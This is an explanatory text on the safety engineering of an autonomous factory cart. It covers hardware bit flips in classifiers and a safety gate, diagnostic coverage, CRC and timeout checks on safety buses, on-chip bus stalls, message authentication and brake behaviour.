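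Silent data corruption is a wrong result with no error signal, and both flips and defects can produce it. It is more dangerous for the cart than a crash of the gate's chip, because the brake controller brakes when commands stop arriving but cannot distinguish a wrong "permit" from a correct one.

Before building a chip, engineers usually estimate how often it will fail. Nabil, Saied and colleagues explain in *Pre-Silicon Verification of Software Safety Mechanisms* that reliability standards such as IEC 62380 supply equations for a base failure rate, with inputs such as the number of transistors. Counts of faults recorded in service would be better evidence. Daniels worked on software for the Airbus A380's landing gear that recorded every corruption it detected, but he has not seen the totals. He suspects that bit flips are quite common at cruising altitude. A rate measured there would be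 too high for a factory, because the atmosphere absorbs some of the radiation that causes flips before it reaches the ground. Geissler and colleagues expect chips to become more susceptible as their memory gets denser, so old figures may be too low for a new chip. The failure rates for the cart below are assumptions, like its other numbers.

### How flips affect a classifier

Many networks store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The effect of a bit flip depends almost entirely on which bit flips. If a weight is 0.5, flipping the lowest fraction bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10^38. The resulting error then spreads through the later layers.

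Geissler and colleagues measured how often flipping one bit changes the output of the standard image classifiers ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet. For each photograph, they flipped one random bit in either a weight or an activation (an intermediate result). They ran 10,000 such injections and repeated the experiment ten times. Among images that a network had classified correctly, flipping a bit in a weight silently changed the class in 1.8% to 2.4% of cases, and flipping a bit in an activation did so in 1.3% to 1.6%.

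About 98% of the flips therefore did no harm. Nearly all the harmful flips in weights were in the highest exponent bit. One random flip in 32 (3.1%) hits that bit, so more than half of the flips there must have changed the class. The bit is normally 0 because trained weights are close to zero. The next three bits are almost always 1, so flipping one of them makes the weight smaller, which rarely matters.

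A network's tolerance decreases quickly as faults accumulate. When the researchers flipped ten bits per image, all of them sign or exponent bits, the share of silent misclassifications rose to at least 50% for faults in weights and 32% for faults in activations.

In 2025, Nabil and colleagues injected faults into the circuit design of an accelerator, the NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA), whereas the experiments above changed numbers in software. A hardware emulator ran the design, while a virtual processor ran Linux and NVIDIA's driver. For each fault, their program reset the design, injected the fault, ran the workload, removed the fault and compared the result with a fault-free run. The workload was ResNet-18, a small classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

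A single fault reduced accuracy by about 10%, and 32 simultaneous faults reduced it by 95%. The single-fault figure is much higher than in the software experiments, but the two are not directly comparable because Nabil and colleagues targeted critical signals in the convolution, pooling and activation circuits, whereas Geissler and colleagues chose locations at random. Nabil and colleagues also call the 10% a "detection rate" in one place, so it is unclear exactly what they counted. A 95% loss leaves accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, so the test set may have been small, or some runs may have produced no usable answer.

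Random flips are probably a minor concern for design two, as rounding was, because the classifier makes far more mistakes on its own than flips would cause. A corrupted weight is still worth detecting, because until the next restart it could make the cart miss people it would normally recognise.

### How flips affect the gate

The gate has none of this tolerance because its output is a single bit. If that bit changes from "block" to "permit", the cart moves. The table gives the worst case for several faults when all the cart's other quantities are at their limits.

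| Fault in the gate | Effect | Cart's speed at contact |
|---|---|---|
| Output flips to "permit" for one cycle, when the gate should first refuse | Braking starts 0.05 s late | 0.6 m/s |
| Threshold falls from 1,500 to 1,244 mm | The gate refuses 0.256 m too late | 1.0 m/s |
| Threshold falls from 1,500 to 476 mm | The gate refuses 1.024 m too late | 2.0 m/s |
| Output stuck at "permit" | The gate never stops the cart | 2.0 m/s |
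| Threshold rises from 1,500 to 2,012 mm | The cart stops early | No contact |

The spare 0.2 m discussed earlier would cover the first fault, but only because the gate recomputes its output every 0.05 s. If the gate stored "permit" until some event cleared it, the error from one flip could last as long as one from a permanent defect.

Daniels summarises several aviation guidelines that apply to such a gate. One is to keep constants in read-only memory, which would protect the threshold. Others are to rewrite outputs to the hardware in every cycle and to avoid testing for equality. If a brake timer counts down and triggers when it equals zero, a bit flip that takes the counter past zero would prevent the trigger, but a test for "zero or less" would still work. In the SystemSafety mailing list thread *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a contributor says that a condition in new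 A320 software could in theory be more susceptible to particle strikes than the code it replaced.

The gate's main advantage is its small size. ResNet-50 has roughly 25 million weights, or 800 million bits, while a simple gate might store a hundred bits. If every bit is equally likely to flip, the network will have about eight million flips for each flip in the gate. Even if only 2% of the network's flips matter, they will cause far more wrong answers than flips in the gate will. In design one, the cart can tolerate the network's wrong answers.

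### Range supervision

Most harmful flips produce huge numbers, and engineers can use this to detect them. Activation range supervision, which researchers developed around 2019 to 2021, works as follows:

1. Run the healthy network on many images and record the smallest and largest activation in each layer.
2. Add a protection layer after the relevant layers, with those limits built in.
3. During operation, compare every activation with its limits. A value outside them indicates a fault.
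4. Replace the value with a plausible one and continue.

For step 1, Geissler and colleagues used 143,000 ImageNet photographs. The largest normal activations in ResNet-50 ranged from 1 to 45 across layers, so a value near 10^38 is easy to recognise. In all three networks, the limits caught at least about 99% of the single bit flips that silently changed the class.

Ranger, an earlier method, reduces an excessive value to the limit, but the limit is the largest value the layer normally produces, so it can still distort the result. In a comparison of several replacement values, setting the excessive value to zero worked better, as did estimating the original value from the size of the error. Both methods reduced silent misclassifications to about 1% or less, even with ten bit flips per image.

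The researchers organised their results as part of a safety case. For each type of fault, they estimated the probability of loss as

P(loss) = P(fault) × [(1 − P(detection)) + (1 − P(mitigation))]

and multiplied it by the severity of the outcome. If detection and mitigation each succeed 99% of the time, about 2% of faults lead to loss. Range supervision does not change P(fault), which depends on the hardware and its surroundings.

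The severity estimate was based on images from traffic cameras. A mistake counted as critical if it made a road user seem less vulnerable, for example if the network classified a pedestrian as a car or as background. A flipped activation most often changed the answer to "background". For the cart, the equivalent is a false "no person". In the unprotected network, up to 78% of the misclassifications from flipped activations were critical. The two best methods prevented more than 91% of the most common kind.

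Some faults produce infinite or undefined values, which the network cannot repair. With ten flipped weights, this happened in about a quarter of AlexNet's runs, and range supervision did not reduce the share. The safety case depends on Geissler and colleagues' assumption that the system can then repeat the calculation in time or use a fallback, such as another classifier or an emergency stop. On the cart, an emergency stop would need the gate and the brake, so the argument for the classifier depends on A2 to A4.

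Range supervision also cannot detect a classifier's ordinary mistakes. When a network running on fault-free hardware misses a worker behind a rack, all its activations may be within their normal limits.

### Checked execution for part of a network

Another approach is to repeat calculations and compare the results. Repeating a whole network at least doubles the computation, so *Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks with Reliability Guarantee* (Doran and Veljanovska, 2024) proposes checking only the part on which a critical decision depends. In its example, the network may report a stop sign only if a separate, deterministic block confirms that the object is an octagon.

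Both paths share the network's first layer. One of its filters is a fixed edge detector instead of a learned pattern. In the part of the layer needed for the octagon test, the system does every multiplication twice and tries again if the products differ. An error counter rises by a set amount after each mismatch and falls by one after each correct operation, so the system can recover from an isolated error but reports a failure when errors come close together. The octagon test then measures the distance from the sign's centre to its edge in every direction. An octagon gives a curve with eight peaks. Software converts the measured curve into a short string and compares it with the expected string.

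Despite the paper's title, the evidence so far concerns feasibility, and the researchers injected no faults. They ran the first layer of AlexNet in Python, which took 302 s when each multiplication was done once and 649 s when each was done twice. The standard TensorFlow library took 0.05 s. They expect a hardware version to be much faster. They also cite earlier research which concluded that protecting only some layers could not guarantee reliable execution.

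Repeating a multiplication on the same circuit catches most transient faults, but a multiplier with a stuck bit can give the same wrong product twice. The octagon test confirms that something is present, so it prevents false stop signs but cannot recover a sign that the network missed. The cart in design two is harder to protect this way because its dangerous answer is "no person", and an empty aisle has no characteristic shape for a simple test to confirm.

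### Error-correcting memory, lockstep and voting

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each word, calculated from the data. If one bit flips, the memory can use the pattern of mismatches to locate and correct it. Geissler and colleagues note that it typically cannot correct several flips in the same word, and that designers often protect only selected blocks because of its cost. Airliners typically use error-correcting memory, according to Daniels, but it does not protect the registers and cache inside the processor. Some manufacturers of graphics processors have started to add error-correcting codes to caches and data paths. Even complete coverage would not help if the processor calculated the wrong value before storing it, because the memory would preserve that value.

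Software can protect important data in a similar way. Daniels's team kept three copies of each critical value in the A380 landing gear system, one of them with every bit inverted. If one copy changed, the software restored it from another. The cart's gate could store its threshold like this, but it should brake after any disagreement instead of using the majority value. If a voltage dip set all three copies to zero, the two ordinary copies would read 0 and the inverted one would decode to 4,095 in a 12-bit register. The majority value would be 0, and the gate would permit motion at every positive reading.

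A lockstep processor protects the calculation itself. Two processors run the same program at most two clock cycles apart, and a comparator checks their outputs to the bus. The comparator cannot identify which processor is wrong, so the unit usually resets after a mismatch. Doran and Veljanovska give the example of anti-lock brakes, where a reset returns control to the driver. On the cart, a mismatch can apply the brake. Lockstep therefore suits the gate but is less suitable for an AI accelerator, where one faulty element among 128 would stop the whole system.

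Lockstep misses any error that both processors share. If a range sensor reads too high, both calculate the same wrong answer, and a software bug affects both equally. The comparator can also fail, so engineers have to test it by giving it a deliberate mismatch.

With a third channel, the system can continue after a fault. Three computers perform the same calculation, and a voter passes on the majority result. This takes at least three times as much computation, and a failure of the voter can make the whole system fail. Voting also protects only the results that reach the voter. If Daniels's conjecture about the A320 is right, L104 included a function that the other computers did not check, so the aircraft's redundancy could not correct an error in that function.

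Time also matters. On the A320, a pitch-down of four to five seconds caused only minor injuries because there was plenty of room below the aircraft. The cart travels 8 m in four seconds.

### Diagnostic coverage

Engineers summarize the performance of a system's built-in checks as its diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the checks together detect in time. Nabil and colleagues measured the detection rates of three software checks on a small communication controller. They held each of 41 critical signals at 0 and then at 1, which gave 82 faults.

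| Check | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| Timeout | 44.0% |
| Checksum on the data | 48.7% |
| Reading data back after writing it | 65.0% |
| Timeout and checksum | 91.4% |
| Timeout and reading back | 96.3% |

The timeout and the checksum detect almost entirely different faults, since their separate shares add up to 92.7%, only slightly more than the 91.4% they detect together. The timeout detects stuck control logic, and the checksum detects incorrect data. A second check of the same kind would have added much less coverage.

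The 96.3% figure is 79 of the 82 faults, with each fault weighted equally. In a real chip, some faults are much more likely than others. If the three faults the checks missed were in large or fragile parts of the circuit, the true coverage would be lower.

For the cart, suppose the gate's electronics have a raw rate of 1e-6 dangerous failures per hour and that the built-in checks have a coverage of 97%. The rate of undetected dangerous failures is then

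1e-6 × (1 − 0.97) = 3e-8 per hour

or 30 FIT. The target for the whole safety function is 100 FIT, so 70 FIT remain for the sensor, the bus and the brake. This result is very sensitive to the coverage. At 94%, the rate doubles to 60 FIT, and at 90% the gate alone uses the entire target.

Detecting a failure counts in this calculation only if the cart still has time to stop safely. If the threshold includes a 0.2 m margin, a stuck "permit" must trigger the brake with no more than 0.1 s of added delay at full speed. A self-test that runs once a minute would therefore contribute almost nothing to the calculation, even if it found every defect in the gate.

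### Two channels and common causes

The designer might instead add a second gate, with its own sensor, which can stop the cart independently. Each channel has a raw rate λ of 1e-6 dangerous failures per hour. Assume for now that there are no continuous checks, but that a test every 8 hours finds any failed channel and keeps the cart out of service until someone repairs the channel.

The cart is in danger only if both channels fail between two tests. Either channel may fail first, so first failures occur at a rate of 2λ. On average, 4 hours remain until the next test, and the probability that the other channel also fails in that time is about 4λ. The rate at which both fail is therefore

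2λ × 4λ = 8λ² = 8e-12 per hour

This is over ten thousand times better than the target. The fleet of a thousand carts, operating four million hours a year in total, would have one such failure about every 31,000 years.

The calculation assumes that the two failures are independent, and in a real cart they will not be entirely. Suppose that 2% of each channel's dangerous failures are common-cause failures, which disable the other channel too. They occur at a rate of

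0.02 × 1e-6 = 2e-8 per hour

That is 2,500 times the independent rate, so it accounts for almost all of the total. The fleet would now have a double failure about every 12 years. Testing every hour instead of every 8 hours would reduce the independent rate to 1e-12, but the total would still be about 2e-8.

Adding the second channel therefore helps only slightly more than 97% diagnostic coverage on a single channel, which gave a rate of 3e-8. A design with both could reach 6e-10 if continuous checks detected 97% of the common-cause failures as well. But a shared cause, such as the slow clock described earlier, may also disable the checks.

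The 2% is hard to verify because even a large fleet would take decades to produce enough double failures. Engineers usually estimate the share from how well the design separates the channels and how much the channels differ, and they need to repeat the estimate after every change. If a later version of the cart puts both gates on one chip to save money, and the shared supply and clock raise the common-cause share to 10%, the rate becomes 1e-7 per hour. The gates would then use up the whole target, even though the logic in each one was still correct.

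Identical software creates a similar dependence, but the 2% covers only random hardware failures. Two gates with the same program have the same vulnerable register, and a fleet-wide update can introduce it into every cart overnight. Using two different programs, or one programmed gate and one with a hard-wired threshold, would reduce this risk but would require verifying a second design.

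## Whether messages on the bus arrive intact and on time

The cart's gates can stop it only if their decisions reach the brake controller, however many gates it has. A3 covers this step and allows 0.05 s for it. Suppose a gate sends 100 messages a second, each containing either "permit" or "block". The cart may fail to stop if a "block" arrives as a "permit", if an old "permit" arrives after the gate has changed its decision, or if the controller receives a "permit" meant for another cart.

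### Eight ways for a message to go wrong

No single check can establish bus integrity. According to the summary in IEC (2021), IEC 61784-3, the international standard for safety messages on industrial networks, distinguishes eight types of error. The OPC Foundation, an industry body that writes communication standards for factories, matches each type to the checks in its OPC UA Safety protocol. The examples in the table are for the cart.

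| Error | Example | Checks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | A "block" arrives as a "permit" | Checksum |
| Unintended repetition | A network switch sends an old "permit" again | Message number, timeout |
| Incorrect sequence | A "permit" arrives after the "block" that replaced it | Message number |
| Loss | A "block" never arrives | Message number, timeout |
| Unacceptable delay | A "block" arrives half a second late | Timeout |
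| Insertion | An extra message appears in the stream | Message number |
| Masquerade | A diagnostic message looks like a command from the gate | Message number, sender identifier, checksum |
| Addressing | The brake controller receives another cart's "permit" | Sender identifier |

Carmakers use much the same combination. The end-to-end protection in AUTOSAR, their shared software standard, adds a checksum, a counter and an identifier to each message.

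The simpler checks still need care. If a device restarts often and always begins counting from the same number, an old message may carry a number that the receiver expects. The OPC Foundation therefore requires the receiver to store its last number permanently, start from a random 32-bit number, or do something equivalent. Identifiers must also be unique. A manufacturer can number the devices in one cart, but can't easily do the same for every machine that might share its network, so the protocol adds a second identifier with at least 96 random bits. The chance that two of these random identifiers match is below one in 10^28.

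### A cyclic redundancy check by hand

A checksum is a short number that the sender calculates from the message and attaches to it. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. Safety protocols mostly use a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which is the remainder of a division. *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms to Ensure Critical Data* (Koopman, Driscoll and Hall, 2015), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, found that CRCs often detect far more errors than checksums that add up the data.

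The division replaces subtraction with "exclusive or": two equal bits give 0, two different bits give 1, and nothing carries over to the next column. Take the four-bit message 1100. Its first three bits are the message number, 6, and its last bit is the gate's decision, with 0 for "block" and 1 for "permit". The sender and receiver have agreed on the divisor 1011. The sender appends three zeros to the message, lines up the divisor with the leftmost 1, combines the two, and repeats:

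1. 1100000 and 1011000 give 0111000.
2. 0111000 and 0101100 give 0010100.
3. 0010100 and 0010110 give 0000010.

The remainder is the last three bits, 010, so the sender transmits 1100010. The receiver divides all seven bits by 1011 and accepts the message if the remainder is zero.

Suppose interference flips the fourth bit, which turns "block" into "permit". The receiver gets 1101010, finds a remainder of 011 and rejects the message. But if interference also flips the sixth and seventh bits, the receiver gets 1101001, which leaves no remainder, so the brake controller accepts a "permit" that the gate never sent. The three flips form the pattern 1011, the divisor itself, and a CRC misses every error pattern that the divisor divides evenly.

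This small code detects all errors of one or two bits but misses 7 of the 35 possible three-bit errors. Its Hamming distance, the smallest number of flips that can turn one valid message into another, is therefore 3. Real CRCs work the same way with longer divisors, which leave remainders of 16 or 32 bits. Engineers call the divisor a polynomial because they treat its bits as coefficients, so 1011 stands for x³ + x + 1.

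### The black channel

The network between the gate and the brake controller may include switches, radio links and driver software that nobody built to a safety standard. Assessing all of it would be expensive, and the factory would have to repeat the assessment after every change. The black-channel approach in IEC (2021) avoids this by treating the network as untrusted and placing all the checks in the devices at its ends.

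OPC UA Safety and an older factory protocol, PROFIsafe, both follow this approach. OPC UA Safety also adopted PROFIsafe's safety mechanisms, according to *OPC UA Safety* by PI, the organisation behind PROFIsafe. The network may store messages or resend them any number of times, and its own error checks don't matter. Assessors examine only the software and hardware that create and check the safety messages, but the devices at both ends must meet the safety standard for the intended use.

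When the receiver detects an error, it discards the message. If errors come too often, it gives its application only binary zeros instead of the received values. The cart's designer should therefore use 0 for "block", as in the example above.

A fault, such as a blank memory, can also produce zeros. In the small example, the check bits for the message 0000 are 000, so a string of seven zeros is valid. OPC UA Safety avoids accepting such a string by starting the CRC calculation from 1 instead of 0, replacing a result of zero with 1, and making the receiver ignore any all-zero message.

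### The residual error rate

At 100 messages a second, the brake controller receives 360,000 messages an hour. If interference corrupts one in a million, 0.36 corrupted messages arrive per hour. The residual error rate is the rate at which such messages pass every check. Suppose that corruption scrambles a message so thoroughly that the check bits can match only by chance. The rate is then:

- with a 16-bit check, 0.36 / 2^16 ≈ 5.5e-6 per hour
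- with a 32-bit check, 0.36 / 2^32 ≈ 8.4e-11 per hour

A common allowance for the network is 1% of the failure rate for the whole safety function. The trade magazine Control Design applies this share to SIL 3, whose limit is 1e-7 per hour, and obtains 1e-9 per hour, or 1 FIT. With the 16-bit check, the network's failure rate is about 5,500 times this allowance and 55 times the cart's entire target. With the 32-bit check, the rate is about one-twelfth of the allowance.

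Koopman and colleagues reached similar figures for a hypothetical autopilot panel that sends 64-byte messages 20 times a second, with one bit in 100 million wrong. A perfectly mixing 16-bit check would miss 5.6e-6 corrupted messages an hour and a 32-bit one would miss 8.8e-11, so only the 32-bit check meets the limit of 1e-9.

They then showed that a 10-bit CRC would be enough if bits flip independently. This shorter check does better because most corrupted messages at that error rate contain a single wrong bit, and the chosen CRC detects every error of one or two bits. It misses 23,126 of the roughly 23.6 million possible three-bit errors, which gives about 1.7e-15 undetected errors per hour. The study reports 2.8e-16 because its calculation counts each combination of three bits six times, but the conclusion is the same.

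The cart's messages would benefit in the same way. If they are 100 bits long, one corrupted message in a million also means roughly one wrong bit in 100 million. Two-bit errors would then occur about 1.8e-7 times an hour, which is far above the allowance, but three-bit errors would occur only about 5.8e-14 times an hour. Any code that detects all one- and two-bit errors would meet the allowance, even if it detected no others.

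The designer of a black channel cannot rely on this, because a faulty switch may scramble a message instead of flipping a single bit. Koopman and colleagues warn that nobody can establish how likely particular error patterns are in such complex electronics. The OPC Foundation more cautiously calculates the undetected share for every relevant message length and bit error probability. For the CRC in OPC UA Safety, the share never exceeds 4e-10, slightly worse than the 2.3e-10 expected from pure chance. At a share of 4e-10, the cart's residual error rate is 1.4e-10 per hour, still within the allowance.

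### How the assumptions have failed

The calculation assumes that corruption is random, that engineers know how often it happens, that the polynomial suits the messages, and that the checker works. Each assumption has caused problems or easily could.

On CAN, a network that most cars use, two flipped bits can be enough to cause an error that the CRC misses. The specification of CAN's aviation version, ARINC 825, credited the CRC with a Hamming distance of 6, which would mean that it detects any five flips. A CAN sender inserts an opposite bit after every run of five equal bits to keep the receivers synchronised, and the receivers remove these bits before checking the CRC. If one flip makes an inserted bit look like data and another makes a data bit look inserted, the message keeps its length but everything in between shifts by one place. The receivers then check the CRC on a message with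 many wrong bits instead of two. ARINC 825 adds a second CRC for critical messages. Koopman and colleagues simulated a corrected draft of this second CRC and found that it made undetected errors rarer, but two flips could still cause one.

A single flipped bit can defeat a CRC if it changes the message's length field, because the receiver then looks for the check bits in the wrong place and may find data that happens to match. FlexRay, another car network, protects the length with a separate CRC in a fixed position. The cart can avoid the problem by using messages of one fixed length. In FireWire, a standard for connecting computers and other devices, the CRC calculation mistakenly takes the bits of each byte in the opposite order from transmission. Its 32-bit CRC should detect any burst of errors up to 32 bits long, but because of this mismatch it is guaranteed to detect only bursts of up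 to 25 bits.

Error rates are often assumptions too. Engineers may take the figure from a network standard, but Koopman and colleagues point out that the standard requires that rate without guaranteeing it. The rate may not hold for different cables in a harsher environment. The researchers call for tests with the real receivers, the worst cable and the most difficult bit patterns, and warn that the rate can rise as equipment ages. On the cart, a loose connector that raised the share of corrupted messages from one to twelve in a million would use up the margin of the 32-bit check.

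OPC UA Safety enforces a limit on the error rate instead of trusting an estimate. For uses up to SIL 3, the receiver tolerates one detected error, but if another follows within 60 minutes, it switches to the safe values until an operator intervenes. A working link therefore has at most about one error an hour, and the residual rate is at most

1 × 4e-10 = 4e-10 per hour

This works because the receiver detects almost every corrupted message, so its error count is close to the true number. However, it would also stop the cart often. At 0.36 corrupted messages an hour, the chance that another error occurred in the preceding hour is 1 − e^−0.36, or about 30%, so the cart would stop for an operator about once every nine hours. The OPC Foundation treats more than one such stop a day as a sign that someone should check the installation, and a cart that runs two shifts would exceed that. An error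 rate of one in a million is therefore too high for this protocol, even though it is acceptable in the simple calculation.

Many designers choose a polynomial because it is popular. Ethernet's CRC-32 is guaranteed to detect any five flipped bits only in data of up to 268 bits. Another 32-bit polynomial does so up to 32,738 bits with the same number of added bits. Even a good polynomial can be weak at certain message lengths. The OPC Foundation shows examples in which the share of undetected errors is several orders of magnitude above its limit, and the worst case does not always occur at the highest bit error probability. A designer who lengthens the cart's messages therefore has to repeat the analysis.

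The checker can also fail. If a fault makes the brake controller accept every message, all 0.36 corrupted messages an hour get through. Suppose that such faults occur at a rate of 1e-7 per hour and that a self-test finds them every T hours. On average, the checker has then been faulty for a share of 1e-7 × T/2 of the time, and the rate of accepted errors is

0.36 × 1e-7 × T/2 = 1.8e-8 × T per hour

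To stay within 1e-9, T can be at most 0.056 hours, or a little over three minutes. The gate could regularly send a message with a deliberately wrong CRC and confirm that the brake controller rejects it. The controller would have to recognise this as a test, or its error counter would stop the cart.

The harm from an undetected error depends partly on what the messages contain. The hypothetical autopilot panel sends changes to the altitude setting, so one error leaves the setting wrong until someone notices. The cart's gate sends its whole decision every time, so the next message corrects a false "permit" after 0.01 s. If the brake controller releases the brake only after several consecutive "permit" messages, an isolated false one cannot start a stationary cart.

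### Silence as an order to brake

A checksum can't detect a message that never arrives, so the cart treats a missing message as "block". If no valid "permit" arrives within 0.05 s, for example because someone has cut the cable, the brake controller applies the brake and the cart stops. A3 therefore no longer requires messages to be delivered.

The timer can still expire too late if it starts at the wrong moment. Suppose messages take 0.04 s to cross the network and each "permit" restarts the timer when it arrives. A "permit" sent just before the gate changes its decision then restarts the timer 0.04 s after the change. If the network then fails, the brake controller reacts 0.09 s after the change instead of 0.05 s. At full speed the cart travels an extra 0.08 m, and in the worst case it hits the obstacle at about 0.6 m/s.

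A growing queue is worse because it can delay messages without the timer ever running out. If a switch holds every message for two seconds, "permit" messages still arrive at regular intervals, in the right order and with correct numbers, and the cart travels 4 m before the first "block" message arrives.

OPC UA Safety prevents this by having the receiver request each message. The request contains a number, and the response must contain the same number. The receiver starts its timer when it sends the request, so it can limit the age of the response with its own clock, and the two devices' clocks need not be synchronized.

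On the cart, the brake controller could send 100 numbered requests a second and treat each "permit" as valid for 0.05 s after the controller sent the matching request. Once the gate decides to block, every "permit" still in the network answers an earlier request, so they all expire within 0.05 s of the decision. If the controller checks its timer every 0.01 s, it may detect the expiry one cycle late, so the designer should set the limit to 0.04 s.

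The limit must also be long enough for normal operation. The OPC Foundation's rule is

timeout ≥ request delay + sender's processing + answer delay + receiver's processing

If the cart's messages take at most 0.005 s in each direction and each device needs up to 0.01 s, the timeout must be at least 0.03 s. A shorter timeout would stop the cart when nothing is wrong, and staff who get used to false stops may begin restarting it without looking for the cause.

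With this design, A3 requires less of the network and more of the brake controller. The controller's clock must run at the right speed, its timer must work, and it must brake when a "permit" expires. These are properties of one small device, which engineers can test more easily than every cable and switch in the network.

### Stalls on a bus inside a chip

Some buses connect components on a single chip. If the gate and the classifier share an FPGA, they may also share a path to memory, and the classifier can then delay the gate without sending it a message.

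*Cut and Forward*, by Restuccia and Kastner, shows that one component can block all the others on AXI, a common standard for on-chip buses, without breaking any rule. To write to memory, a component first sends a request, which reserves the path, and then supplies the data. AXI sets no deadline for the data, does not let other components' data pass in the meantime, and provides no way to cancel the request, so the path stays blocked if the component pauses. Restuccia and Kastner observed such pauses during normal operation of a commercial neural-network accelerator, so the blocking can happen without an attacker.

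Their test chip had three components: a filter for data from a critical sensor, a neural-network accelerator and a general-purpose data mover. When they made the data mover reserve the path and stall, the neural network dropped to zero frames per second and the filter's response time had no upper limit. Only a full reset of the bus would have freed the path.

An older remedy, store and forward, collects all the data for a write before reserving the path. A single AXI write can contain 256 words, so this needs a large buffer and takes time. Cut and Forward divides the write into small blocks and reserves the path only when a whole block is ready. It collects the next block while sending the current one. If a component stalls, its data wait in its own buffer and the path stays free.

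| | Ordinary bus | Store and forward | Cut and Forward, 4-word blocks | Cut and Forward, 16-word blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest added wait per write, in clock cycles | 0 | 256 | 4 | 16 |
| Filter's average response time | 52 µs | 78 µs | 54 µs | 55 µs |
| Lookup tables in the bus circuit | 2,950 | 5,902 | 3,088 | 3,099 |
| Other components keep running during a stall | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

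The designer can also calculate that a write takes at most N × d + C cycles, where N is the number of components sharing the path, d is the maximum number of cycles an ordinary write takes, and C is the number of words in each block. This bound depends on the rest of the bus and the memory controller working correctly, which Restuccia and Kastner assume.

In *Safety Verification of Third-Party Hardware Modules via Information Flow Tracking*, Meza, Restuccia and colleagues look for stalls during design. They attach a monitor to each component in a simulation, and the test fails if a component holds up the bus for longer than its set limit. The test detected the stalls that the researchers had introduced on purpose, but a simulation cannot reveal a stall that its test runs never trigger.

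The cart stops when the gate's messages stop, but a stall inside the gate's chip may not interrupt them. If the gate reads distances from shared memory and a stall prevents new readings from arriving there, the gate can still answer every request promptly using the last distance it read. The brake controller then receives intact, correctly numbered "permit" messages based on an old reading. The gate therefore also has to check the reading's age and not permit motion if the reading is too old. Connecting the range sensor directly to the gate would remove the shared path.

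### Deliberate senders

In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet. They got in through its entertainment system and sent messages on the car's internal network, some of which disabled the brakes at low speed. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

A checksum detects accidental changes, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who writes a false "permit", because the attacker can calculate the matching CRC as easily as the gate can. Message numbers and identifiers don't help either if the attacker can read the bus, because the attacker can copy the identifier and answer each request with that request's number. The OPC Foundation leaves security out of its protocol and requires a separate threat and risk analysis for the finished system.

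The usual defence is a message authentication code, a short tag calculated from the message and a secret key that only the gate and the brake controller hold. An attacker without the key has to guess the tag, which at 100 guesses a second would take about 47 hours on average for a 24-bit tag and about 16 months for a 32-bit tag. The calculation must include the request number, or the attacker could record a genuine "permit" and send it again later. The brake controller can also apply the brake after a few wrong tags, which makes guessing impractical but gives the attacker an easy way to stop the cart.

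Authentication takes up message space and processing time. A classic CAN message holds at most eight bytes of data, and a 32-bit tag takes half of them. Both devices must calculate the tag within the processing time that the timeout allows. Managing the keys may be the larger burden. The factory has to install them, keep them secret and replace them whenever a technician changes a controller, because a cart with mismatched keys will not move.

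A message with a tag still needs a CRC. A 24-bit tag misses random corruption with a probability of about 1 in 2^24, so a tag alone would let through 0.36 / 2^24, or about 2.1e-8, corrupted messages an hour, roughly 21 times the allowance. Unlike a CRC, a tag is also not guaranteed to detect every error of a few bits. The CRC can lose that guarantee too if the sender encrypts it together with the message, because one flipped bit on the bus can become many wrong bits after decryption. Koopman and colleagues advise designers to assume that even a single flipped bit may then go undetected.

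The tag proves only that someone with the key sent the message. In design one, the planner and classifier run on a large computer that has far more software than the gate and may have a network connection. If the key is also stored there, an attacker who takes over that computer can sign a "permit" without involving the gate. The key must therefore be stored only in the gate's chip and the brake controller.

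## Whether the actuator responds as assumed

Even when a "block" reaches the brake controller intact and on time, the brake still has to apply force to the wheels. Under A4, the brake grips within 0.10 s and then decelerates the cart at 2 m/s² or more. It is easier to overlook that the brake must also keep gripping until the cart stops, and that a stationary cart with its brake applied must be safe for the people around it.

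### Delay, force and duration

Suppose springs push the cart's brake pads against a disc, and an electromagnet holds the pads off while the cart drives. The controller brakes by switching off the magnet's current.

The onset delay is the time the magnetic field takes to fade plus the time the pads take to reach the disc. Wear gives the pads further to travel, and cold grease slows them down. Some switching circuits also lengthen the delay, because current keeps circulating through the coil for a while after the controller has switched it off. If the onset takes 0.20 s instead of 0.10 s, the cart has only 0.8 m left for braking and hits the obstacle at about 0.9 m/s.

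The braking force depends on the pads and springs, but the deceleration also depends on the load. Suppose the cart has a mass of 200 kg empty and 500 kg fully loaded. A force of 1,000 N slows the full cart by 2 m/s², the assumed minimum, and the empty cart by 5 m/s². Overloading the cart by 100 kg reduces the deceleration to 1.67 m/s². Oil on the pads, overheating and weak springs reduce the force itself.

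Grip on the floor sets a separate limit on deceleration, because the tyres slide if braking requires more grip than they have. If all the wheels brake, the deceleration cannot exceed μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and floor and g is 9.8 m/s². The cart therefore needs a μ of at least 0.2. Dry concrete easily provides this, but a floor with a film of oil may not. At a μ of 0.1, even a perfect brake achieves only about 1 m/s². The load does not change this limit, since it adds grip and inertia in the same proportion. However, if the cart brakes only two wheels that carry half its weight, it needs a μ of 0.41.

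The braking force also has to last for the whole stop. A stop from 2 m/s takes one second of full braking. If a fault restores the magnet's current after half a second, the cart is still moving at 1 m/s with 0.25 m to go, and it hits the obstacle a quarter of a second later. Heat can also reduce the force, but more slowly. One stop of the full cart produces 1,000 J, enough to warm a kilogram of steel by about two degrees, so a single stop does no damage. But a brake that never fully releases can heat up for hours and have much less force when the cart has to stop.

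This brake grips when the power fails. A brake that needs electric current or hydraulic pressure to grip would lose its force instead, so it needs a reserve of energy, and someone has to check that the reserve is full.

### Three hydraulic systems lost in four seconds

An aircraft cannot rely on springs in the same way, because no fixed position of its control surfaces is safe in every situation. On 4 August 2026, an Air India Airbus A320 was cruising at 36,000 feet on its way from Phuket to Delhi when its flight control system detected the loss of one hydraulic system and, four seconds later, of the other two. According to the *Preliminary Report* from India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, the aircraft rose 372 feet above its assigned altitude and then fell 292 feet below it. Twenty-four people received medical help, four of whom had serious injuries.

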